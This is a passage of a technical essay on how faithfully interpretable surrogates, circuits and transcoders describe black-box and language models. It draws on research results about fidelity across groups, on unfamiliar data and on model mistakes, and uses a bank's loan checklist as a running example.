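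Surrogates narrowed the gap slightly. On average, they scored higher than readable models trained directly on the true answers, by a statistically significant margin. The gain came from data sets where the black box was ahead, and the rest showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the black box filters out noise and anomalies before the surrogate learns from its answers. The TREPAN trees fit this account, since they beat trees trained on the true answers in all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks.

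Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the models. They used scores on the test data to pick the best of five kinds of surrogate and the best of three kinds of directly trained model. The best of five will tend to score higher than the best of three, even if surrogates have no real advantage.

Using an explainable surrogate in place of the black box lowers accuracy by the gap between the two models, and they must disagree on at least that share of cases. A limit of seven elements therefore forces the surrogate to misdescribe the black box only slightly on most data sets, but a great deal on a few.

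### Tasks where a simple model is enough

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) revisits the claim that simple models often match black boxes on structured data and explains why this should hold when outcomes are noisy.

The argument begins with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models f whose error on the training data is within a small margin θ of the best model's:

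error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

If the set of models nearly as accurate as the best is large, it probably contains some simple ones. Semenova and colleagues give an artificial example where the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are nearly as accurate as the best, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model performs about as well as the best complex one. Real simple models are not a random sample, so the researchers also give more natural conditions. The measure of error must change smoothly, and the simpler class must contain a close approximation to every model in the complex class. Shallow trees fail the second condition if the complex class includes parity, because no shallow tree approximates parity closely.

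Rudin uses noise to explain why large Rashomon sets, or sets of models that perform about equally well, should be common. When outcomes are partly random, complex models overfit more easily, so people tend to use simpler classes of model. A larger share of the models in these classes belong to the Rashomon set, which gives someone looking for a readable model many good ones to choose from.

The conditions are hard to check because they concern errors on future cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a practical test, which is to run several very different methods on the same data. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

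Rudin describes a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The readable model also let power engineers spot problems in the data, which led to better predictions. She also cites Bruce Hoadley's finding at the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. These examples are close to the bank's problem, since whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that don't appear on any application form.

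With images and language, by contrast, the right answer involves little chance, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin agrees that very complex networks dominate these tasks. Good simple models are therefore most likely to be scarce for the kinds of data on which the strongest students work.

### How simple is simple?

Rudin's account and the 2022 benchmark conflict less than they appear to, because they use different standards of simplicity. The benchmark allowed seven elements and built its trees one split at a time. Rudin counts as simple anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including trees optimised as a whole. Rudin also includes generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit a separate curve to each input and add the results. A GAM can show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then levelling off, which a model with a fixed weight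 for age cannot do. The benchmark's 69% therefore probably overstates how often a black box would beat the best model Rudin considers simple.

Recent comparisons give mixed support for Rudin's view:

- *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of GAM, outperformed XGBoost, a widely used black box built from many trees, on a collection of regression data sets.
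- *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) found that a gap remained. Its new model, CALM, allows the curve for one input to change depending on the values of others. Over 24 data sets, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap between GAMs and XGBoost when predicting numbers and 31% when predicting classes.
- *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network whose internal features people can interpret. It beat standard readable models on nearly all the data sets tested, so those models had left some accuracy to gain. It also matched the black boxes on several data sets, which suggests that a readable model need not be a small tree or formula.

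CALM also shows how much accuracy a larger explanation can add. Its default version closed 62% of the gap to XGBoost on bicycle-hire data and averaged 4.6 conditional interactions, where one input changes the effect of another. A deeper version closed 85% of the gap but averaged 9.8 interactions, so a reader would have about twice as many to follow.

The bank would need to try several kinds of readable model before concluding that they are worse on its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, generally did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting classes, which is the bank's task, and the characteristics of a data set gave little help in choosing one.

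As with COMPAS and the three-rule list, a simple model can match the student's accuracy without explaining how the student works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical accuracy can attribute opposite effects to the same input. When the Rashomon set (the set of models with nearly equal accuracy) is large, it is easier to find a readable replacement for the student, but a readable model chosen for its accuracy is less likely to work the same way as the student.

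### Does a rule count measure readability?

Researchers still measure comprehensibility mostly by size. *CORTEX* (2025), which introduces a method for extracting rules from networks, measures the number of rules and their average length. Billa and colleagues rely on size because many aspects of interpretability are subjective, which makes them hard to compare across hundreds of data sets.

The number of rules can be a misleading measure of how readable a tree is. In the skin task, the exact tree had fewer rules than the C5 tree (29 against 48), but its rules contain roughly 320 weighted sums, while the C5 rules contain roughly 125 simple comparisons in total. The 2022 benchmark's limit of seven elements is also debatable, because it comes from research on how much people can hold in short-term memory, and a clerk with a printed checklist does not have to memorise it.

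Experiments with readers give more direct evidence. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve using decision tables, trees, plain rules or rules with weighted sums. Participants answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which they also found the easiest to use. This supports Mues and colleagues' decision to redraw the Benelux checklist as a table.

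In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees. The number of leaves mattered less than how far down the tree a person had to read to answer. A clerk explaining one decision may therefore find a large tree with short paths easier to use than a smaller tree with long ones. But an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats all its applicants still has to read every branch.

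## Which cases the explanation gets wrong

A fidelity score shows how many cases an explanation misdescribes, but not which ones. The bank's checklist disagrees with the network on 140 of 1,000 applicants. Those 140 might be spread evenly across all kinds of applicant, or they might be mostly self-employed people or mostly people the network misjudged. The number could also double when the bank starts lending in another country. Someone who uses the checklist to predict the network's answers needs to know where it fails as well as how often.

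### New kinds of data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data still matches it on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten brackets open at once. They tested whether the models chose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back.

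The trained models were always right on familiar patterns of opening and closing, and nearly always right on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than any in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

To find the partner of a closing bracket, the model uses a component called an attention head. The head computes a list of 32 numbers for the current position, compares it with a similar list for each earlier position, and draws most of its information from the positions that match best. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

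- **Dimensionality reduction** keeps only the few directions in which the lists vary most across 1,000 training strings.
- **Clustering** replaces each list with the average of a group of similar lists.
- **One-hot attention** draws all the information from the single best match and ignores the rest.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions in nearly 100% of cases with familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar drop in agreement. Someone who checked either simplification on familiar patterns and then used it to predict the original's behaviour on new ones would wrongly expect the original to fail on some of them.

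The simplified lists seem to record mainly whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is often enough for familiar strings, but the original also uses finer differences between depths, which the simplification discards.

One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the original model closely on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but is still wrong because it also attends to other brackets. One-hot attention removes that interference, so it makes the original look more reliable on deep nesting than it is.

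Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java, simplified one attention head at a time, and tested them on Java and three unfamiliar programming languages. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it less often in the unfamiliar languages. The difference was small for spaces and standard keywords but larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the code. One head appears to help the model copy earlier words. Reducing it to 16 dimensions cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language.

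Unfamiliar data did not always reduce agreement. Java code nested more deeply than the training examples had no discernible effect, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The simplification seems to fail when new cases depend on information it dropped. The experiments simplified one component at a time in small models, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a current language model.

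Refitting the explanation to new data may help. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a network's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. In a small network, the explanation became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from the data used to fit it, while an adapted version stayed almost as faithful as it had been. But a bank entering a new country would first have to notice that its applicants had changed. Such a change can even reverse which model predicts better, as it did for Eshbaugh's house prices.

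### The model's own mistakes

In the code experiments, the simplified models also agreed with the original less often on closing brackets that the original got wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in *circuits*. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers select because it seems to perform a particular task. To test one, they leave it running and replace the outputs of the rest of the network with uninformative values, such as averages over other prompts. If the answers stay the same, they usually count the circuit as faithful.

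One task was to name the person who receives something. In a typical prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone, so the right answer is Sara. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The researchers compared the model with a circuit that earlier researchers had built by hand and with circuits from three automated methods.

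| Circuit | Size | Agreement where GPT-2 small was right | Agreement where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by hand | 26 attention heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-assembled circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on about 98.8% of all prompts, but on only 15.2% of the prompts the model gets wrong. The overall rate is high because the model is almost always right. There are only two names to choose from, so when the circuit disagrees with a wrong answer, it chooses the right one. It therefore corrected about 85% of the model's mistakes. The rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted similarly corrected most of their promoter network's mistakes on training data.

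The automated methods were designed to match GPT-2 small's output probabilities rather than the right answers, even on prompts where the model was wrong. They may have failed on those prompts because GPT-2 small was wrong on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits. But the same problem occurred with a larger model, Gemma-2, which was wrong on 38% of the science questions used to find its circuit. On test questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of Gemma-2's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

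Zhang and colleagues also tried giving mistakes half the total weight when ACDC searched for a circuit. The circuit's agreement with GPT-2 small rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on the model's mistakes but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on its right answers. Over 100,000 prompts, the circuit would match about 245 more mistakes and about 7,600 fewer right answers, so overall fidelity would fall.

Another possible reason is that mistakes tend to be close calls, where a small change in the calculation flips the answer. To check this, the researchers paired each mistake with a right answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. On the naming task, the hand-assembled circuit still matched 94.9% of these right answers but only 14.8% of the mistakes. Close calls mattered more on harder science questions. One circuit for the model Llama-3.1 matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the close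 ones, a lower share than the 54.9% of mistakes it matched.

In another task, a small model had to predict the next argument name in the documentation for a Python function. An EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its right answers, so circuits don't always do worse on mistakes. But a small difference between the two rates can also come from worse agreement on right answers. For a hand-assembled circuit on this task, the difference shrank from 41 points to 8 when the researchers took replacement values from altered prompts instead of averages, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

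A circuit can sometimes be extended to reproduce mistakes it missed. For the naming task, the researchers searched for attention heads that the hand-assembled circuit had left out and restored 63 of their outputs at particular positions in the prompt. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 small got wrong. The circuit's agreement with GPT-2 small rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the mistakes and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on the right answers. Random additions with the same structure brought agreement on mistakes to between 17% and 41%, and shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name brought it to 20%.

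With the restored heads, the larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes, and the object being given affected many of them. For 107 of these mistakes, the circuit switched to the right name when the researchers replaced the information those heads took from the object, such as "bone", with information from the word "snack". The object should have no bearing on who receives it, and the original, hand-assembled circuit gives little reason to think it does.

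### When a surrogate misses successes and when it misses failures

Of the 140 cases the bank's checklist misdescribes, the network gets 110 right, whereas the hand-assembled circuit mostly misdescribes cases that GPT-2 small gets wrong. When there are only two possible answers, the more accurate model is right in most disagreements, so an explanation mostly misdescribes the student's right answers if the student is more accurate than the surrogate, and its mistakes if it is less accurate. In 100,000 prompts, the circuit disagrees with GPT-2 small on roughly 500 that GPT-2 small gets right and 750 that it gets wrong, which makes the circuit slightly more accurate than the whole model (99.4% against 99.1%).

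The checklist matches 88% of the network's right answers but only 70% of its mistakes, so it is more likely to misdescribe a mistake than a right answer. Most of its misdescriptions are still of right answers, because the network gives nine times as many right answers as mistakes. The same is true of the three automated circuits.

Someone who uses the checklist to predict the network's decisions will often expect mistakes the network doesn't make, either rejecting a good applicant or accepting a bad one. They will underestimate the network and may advise applicants to change things that would not affect its decision.

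Someone who uses the hand-assembled circuit to predict GPT-2 small's answers will get almost all of them right but will rarely predict its mistakes. The circuit would therefore be a poor substitute for the model when looking for failures. Running both could still help, because GPT-2 small is wrong on about 60% of the prompts where they disagree, compared with fewer than 1% of all prompts. A disagreement is a good reason to check the model's answer, even though the circuit can't explain what went wrong.

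### Groups of people

An explanation can also be less faithful for some groups of people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this on four data sets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. For each one, they trained a neural network without the person's sex or race, depending on the data set, and fitted several kinds of surrogate to it.

One of these was LIME, a widely used method that fits a separate linear formula for each person. It makes many altered copies of that person's record, gets the network's answer for each, and fits the formula to those answers, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The other surrogates in the table are a generalized additive model (GAM) and a small decision tree, each of which describes the network's answers for everyone. The figures are differences in fidelity between groups, in percentage points. When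 there are more than two groups, they are averaged over all pairs of groups.

| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

For the bar exam, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below its overall average. A law school that knew only the average would greatly overestimate how well LIME's explanations matched the network's decisions about that group.

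Explanations are often least faithful for a minority group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that linear surrogates are less faithful for minority groups whose members lie near complicated boundaries, such as loan applicants with several risk factors at once. But Balagopalan and colleagues found exceptions. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for one sex was 20.6 points below its fidelity for the other and 6.9 points below the overall average. These figures imply that the sex with lower fidelity makes up about two-thirds of the people, so it must be men, who are the majority in this data set.

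In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of LIME's fidelity gap by changing one property of artificial data at a time. Having few training examples from one group made little difference to the gap, which never exceeded 1.6 points. The gap reached 4.5 points when one group's training examples covered only part of the range in the test data, and 27.6 points when the same fact predicted different outcomes in different groups, for instance if longer working hours went with higher income for one sex but not the other.

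That largest gap was for a neural network; in the same test, the gap for logistic regression, a much simpler model, stayed below one point. A network can learn a complicated relationship that a linear surrogate cannot express, so the ability that makes the student more accurate can also make its explanations less equal between groups. Collecting more data on the worse-served group may not fix this. In a test on the real income data, gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points remained even with equal numbers of men and women in the training data.

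Unequal fidelity can mislead someone who checks a surrogate to find out whether the network discriminates. Suppose 1 means accept and 0 means reject, and define the surrogate's error for each applicant as its answer minus the network's. Balagopalan and colleagues show that, for any two groups:

surrogate's gap in acceptance rates − network's gap = average error in the first group − average error in the second

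This follows from writing the surrogate's answer as the network's answer plus an error, averaging within each group, and subtracting one group's average from the other's. Errors can raise or lower a group's acceptance rate, so the surrogate can misstate the gap between groups even when its fidelity is the same for both. Suppose the network accepts 60% of men and 60% of women, and the checklist has 90% fidelity for each group. If all its errors for men are wrong acceptances and all its errors for women are wrong rejections, it accepts 70% of men and 50% of women. An auditor who read only the checklist would wrongly conclude that the network has a 20-point gap. Errors in other directions could hide a real gap.

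Newer studies have found group differences in other kinds of explanation. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) examined methods that score how much each word contributed to a language model's answer. They found a statistically significant difference in explanation quality between male and female inputs in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of model, method, data, measure and training run. That figure covers stability and complexity as well as faithfulness, and some tasks were to identify the gender in a sentence, where gendered words naturally matter most. Differences were less common, though still frequent, in predictions of reoffending.

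An explanation method can be less accurate for one group without responding to group membership itself. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested explanations that language models wrote about predictions for employees. In one comparison, the explanations correctly named the most important feature for 65% of women and 90% of men. The study traced such differences to difficult feature values that were more common in some groups. Explanations were right 34% of the time for young employees and 68% for older ones, and relabelling the young employees as older left their figure almost unchanged, at 32%. None of the group differences appeared in the two most expensive models tested, because they handled the difficult values correctly for everyone.

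Even good fidelity within a group may not help an individual applicant, because agreement can be worse near the case being explained, as it was for Burger's surrogates. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) identifies a related problem with LIME. If a letter attributes a rejection to low savings and a long loan, the applicant will reasonably assume that those two facts usually lead to rejection. LIME's formula can be accurate on average across the altered copies but unreliable for the copies that share both facts. Letting the formula use more facts did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

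## When the answers match but the reasons differ

Even a checklist that matched the network on all 1,000 applicants could rely on different facts. If the applicants with low savings are also the only new clients in the sample, a rule about savings and a rule about years as a client reject the same people. The two rules would give different answers for someone with low savings and a twenty-year history.

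More test cases would separate those two rules, but some differences never show up in the answers. For example, Olah (2025) notes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that many programs sort a list by different steps and return the same result. To compare reasons, researchers have to change the input or something inside the model and check whether both models respond in the same way.

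### Which sentences matter

Chlenski and colleagues changed the input, by deleting one sentence at a time. On yes/no questions, they compared two quantities across their eleven language models:

preference = log P(yes) − log P(no)

effect of a sentence = preference with the full prompt − preference without that sentence

The models agreed more on preferences than on effects, but much of that difference disappears when the questions are grouped by their true answer. The table gives the median squared correlation over all pairs of models.

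| Questions | Agreement on preferences | Agreement on effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| True answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| True answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Two competent models both lean towards yes when the answer is yes and towards no when it is no, which is enough to make their preferences highly correlated across all questions. Among questions with the same true answer, this source of agreement is gone. The effects don't depend on it, because each effect compares a model with itself. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal, because keeping only questions that both models got right narrows the range of preferences and so lowers their correlation.

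So 0.72 overstates how finely the models agree about answers, while their agreement on reasons is moderate however we group the questions. The correlation of 0.45 for effects is well above the 0.175 obtained by shuffling them, but well below the level of at least 0.913 that repeated measurements suggested was achievable. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for effects fell to 0.17, while the median for preferences stayed at 0.72.

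Some explanations carry over from one model to another better than others. Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for choosing at random. On the other two-thirds, Qwen's guess was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when its guess would be right.

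### Similar attention, different effects

With open models, researchers can also compare internal activity. Attention weights, which set how much information a model takes from each earlier word, are popular because they are easy to read. Among the five models whose internals Chlenski and colleagues could examine, the median agreement on average attention was 0.90. Yet one model's attention weights were almost useless for predicting which deletions changed another model's answer, with a median squared correlation of 0.002.

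The researchers then split each deletion's effect into the size of the change in the model's internal state and how far it pointed towards one answer or the other. Models agreed well on size (0.84) but poorly on direction (0.20). Deleting a sentence can strongly affect two models but make one more confident of "yes" and the other less.

These results cover questions with a few fixed answers. Deleting a sentence can also leave a prompt unlike the models' usual inputs. The study excluded Claude and GPT-5 models because the probabilities it required aren't available to users.

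### What "over 90% fidelity" measured

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use small, cheap language models to explain expensive ones. They report more encouraging results, with the small models' explanations achieving over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost.

Liu and colleagues use LIME to fit a linear formula to a small model's answers on 1,000 altered copies of an input, then check how often the formula predicts the large model's answers on such copies. They divide this rate by the rate for a formula fitted to the large model itself. On film-review sentences, the formula fitted to Qwen 14B predicted that model's answers 92.2% of the time and the formula fitted to Qwen 7B predicted them 88.2% of the time, a ratio of 96%.

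This still measures agreement on answers, although the answers are to altered inputs. Suppose GPT-4o calls a review and 88% of its altered copies positive. A formula that always predicts "positive" would score 88% on those copies without identifying any word that matters. That formula would get no credit under Chlenski and colleagues' measure, which depends on how much each deletion changes the preference, even when the answer stays the same.

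Liu and colleagues also screen out inputs on which the small and large models give different answers, and reject small models whose explanations do badly on a trial sample. The screening is sensible, because some small models fail completely. Formulas from Qwen 0.5B, the smallest model, predicted Qwen 14B's answers only 18.2% of the time, far worse than guessing between two options. But the 90% figure covers only the models and inputs that passed the screening. Explaining inputs on which the two models disagree still requires the large model.

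A practical test gives better evidence that the small models' explanations contain information about reasons. Liu and colleagues shortened prompts by removing the worked examples that an explanation rated least important, stopping before GPT-4o lost more than a tenth of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55% using the small models' explanations, and 46% by deleting at random. The small models therefore achieved 92% of GPT-4o's result, but random deletion achieved 76%, so the small models recovered about two-thirds of GPT-4o's advantage over random deletion.

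### Replacing parts of a network

Even when one existing language model can stand in for another, both are hard to interpret. A replacement model is meant to be a stand-in that people can understand. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between words, and then a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a *transcoder*, a separate network that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a much larger set of units called features. A penalty keeps most features inactive at any moment, and people label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

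*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic uses a version called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token (a word or part of a word).

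When the researchers replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest predictions, so the match rate on ordinary text may be higher. It also excludes the original's mistakes, which circuits often fail to reproduce. Because the original was right on every prompt, each mismatch was an error by the replacement model, so its accuracy on this set was also 50%.

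### Exact agreement by adding the errors back

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a weak basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They keep the original model's attention weights fixed, along with the factors it uses to rescale its internal values, and add an error term at every layer and position:

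error term = original MLP output − transcoder's output

The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. But this would happen with any transcoder, even an untrained one, because the error terms supply whatever it gets wrong. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right. A better test is how much of the computation the features account for without the error terms.

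The researchers use the local model to draw a graph of which features influenced which others and the final answer. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G. The graph also includes error terms, but nothing leads into them, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. When someone used scrambled capital letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, almost all the activity on the scrambled words was in error terms, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

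Holding the attention weights fixed leaves another gap in the explanation. When Haiku was asked which of three years World War II ended in, it correctly chose option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option, because that step depended on attention.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs describe the original model by switching off features in that model and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs are informative. The researchers also made the same change in both the local replacement model and the original. The two models' responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged over further layers.

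Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but their responses to these changes were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. Someone who chose a transcoder by how often its answers matched could therefore get a worse account of how the model responds to change.

### A feature for one data point

Olah built a very small example in which a transcoder gets the answer right for the wrong reason. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number separately, using two ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero:

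|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these units. When he then repeated one list (1, 1, 1, followed by zeros) in the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that activated for this list and produced the whole answer at once. The original model has no such feature, since it treats this list like any other.

The sparsity penalty favors the special feature because the original method needs three active features for the repeated list, one for each 1, while the special method needs only one. In Olah's experiments, whether such features appeared depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty, so neither was enough by itself.

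A simple version of the special feature shows what goes wrong. It adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and returns the result (or zero if the result is negative) in all three places. Suppose no other feature is active nearby.

| First three inputs | Original model | Special feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The original model and the transcoder give identical answers on the repeated list. But lowering the first input changes only the first output of the original model, while it changes all three outputs of the transcoder. A person reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the second and third inputs.

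### Matching responses to small changes

The second row of the table suggests fixing this by training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the original does. The *Jacobian* of a model at a given input is a matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. For the three numbers above, the original's Jacobian has a 1 for each input's effect on its own output and 0 everywhere else. The special feature's Jacobian has a 1 in all nine places. *Jacobian matching* adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Here the squared difference is 6, even though the error in the answer is zero.

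Computing the full tables for a large model would take a great deal of computation, so Olah compares how the two models respond to small random changes, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. In the toy problem, this penalty removed the special feature, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly distorted.

Olah presents the idea as preliminary and points out two difficulties. First, features with very large weights that are barely active might make the transcoder's Jacobian look right while adding little to the sparsity penalty or the output. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable. Language models seem to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons it shares with other features. Changing one feature then slightly disturbs the others, and to match exactly, the transcoder would have to copy this interference.

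*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used the Jacobian to test transcoders for real language models. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied a single neuron of the original. Those features alone scored about 0.3, while the rest scored about 0.05.

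The other features were also less consistent. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 256,000 features, about 20,000 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and more than 60% of those were copies of neurons. An explanation built from the remaining features could therefore change if someone retrained the transcoder, which Bewley's definition of consistency rules out.

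The other features can still be useful despite these low scores. Many respond to recognisable patterns, such as particular two-word phrases, that single neurons rarely isolate. Interference would keep even a good transcoder below a perfect score, and the test covers only very small changes. But a feature can be easy to label without showing how the layer computes its output.

### Skipping the middle step

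Olah's special feature replaced three parallel calculations with one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a cross-layer transcoder can also remove a step from a sequence by rewriting a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits.

The demonstration uses a small network built by hand, so we know how it computes its answer. It takes four yes/no inputs and outputs "yes" if the first two differ and the last two differ. The first layer checks each pair, and the second layer combines the results. Separate transcoders trained on each layer recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers for all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features detected combinations of the four inputs and supplied the final answer directly, like entries in a lookup table.

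If someone blocks the results of the pair checks from reaching the second layer, the real network can no longer answer correctly. The cross-layer transcoder predicts that the answer won't change, because the transcoder computes it directly from the inputs.

The sparsity penalty again favours the wrong account. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for a feature depends on the combined length of its output weights across all layers. A feature that contributes with strength 1 to each of ten layers has a combined length of √10, or about 3.2. Ten separate features, each contributing with strength 1 to one layer, have a total of 10. (The actual penalty also levels off for large values.) Using an early feature to produce a later layer's output therefore increases the penalty less than adding a feature to the later layer.

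Large models have no known correct circuit to compare explanations with, so the evidence there is weaker. One test examined how Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a common software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders for each layer suggested that the model combines general knowledge about lists of verbs with some memorisation of this licence. The cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation. Weakening the general verb features made "selling" more likely than "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. These results support the explanation from the per-layer transcoders, but do not prove it.

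Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that cross-layer transcoders shorten chains of features. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. They value the shorter paths because they are easier to follow, and some of the removed steps may only repeat a feature from the previous layer. But they acknowledge that the shorter account is unfaithful where the original model really uses the intermediate steps. An easier explanation can therefore describe the mechanism wrongly even when no answer changes.

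### How far can the mechanisms diverge?

Olah argues that this is less of a worry for transcoders. A transcoder has to predict the original model's internal state at each layer, so it has much less freedom than a surrogate that only has to match the final answer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must hold the same partly sorted list after every step are probably the same program.

This argument is strongest for transcoders that handle each layer separately, because each one must map a layer's true input to its true output in a single step. Even then, the absolute-value example shows that the step itself can be wrong. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because matching the internal states shows what is present at each stage but not which earlier result produced it. In the four-input network, the states matched after both layers for every possible input, but the transcoder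 still derived the second result from the wrong source.

Another reply is that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new cases. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a model will do, and it makes many disputes about mechanisms testable. Olah's special feature fails such a test as soon as the first input drops to 0.9. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models failed it on new patterns. At the bank, a rejected applicant who asks what to change is also asking about a new case, the same person with more savings or a shorter loan. A checklist that matched the original decision for the wrong reasons will often get that new case wrong.

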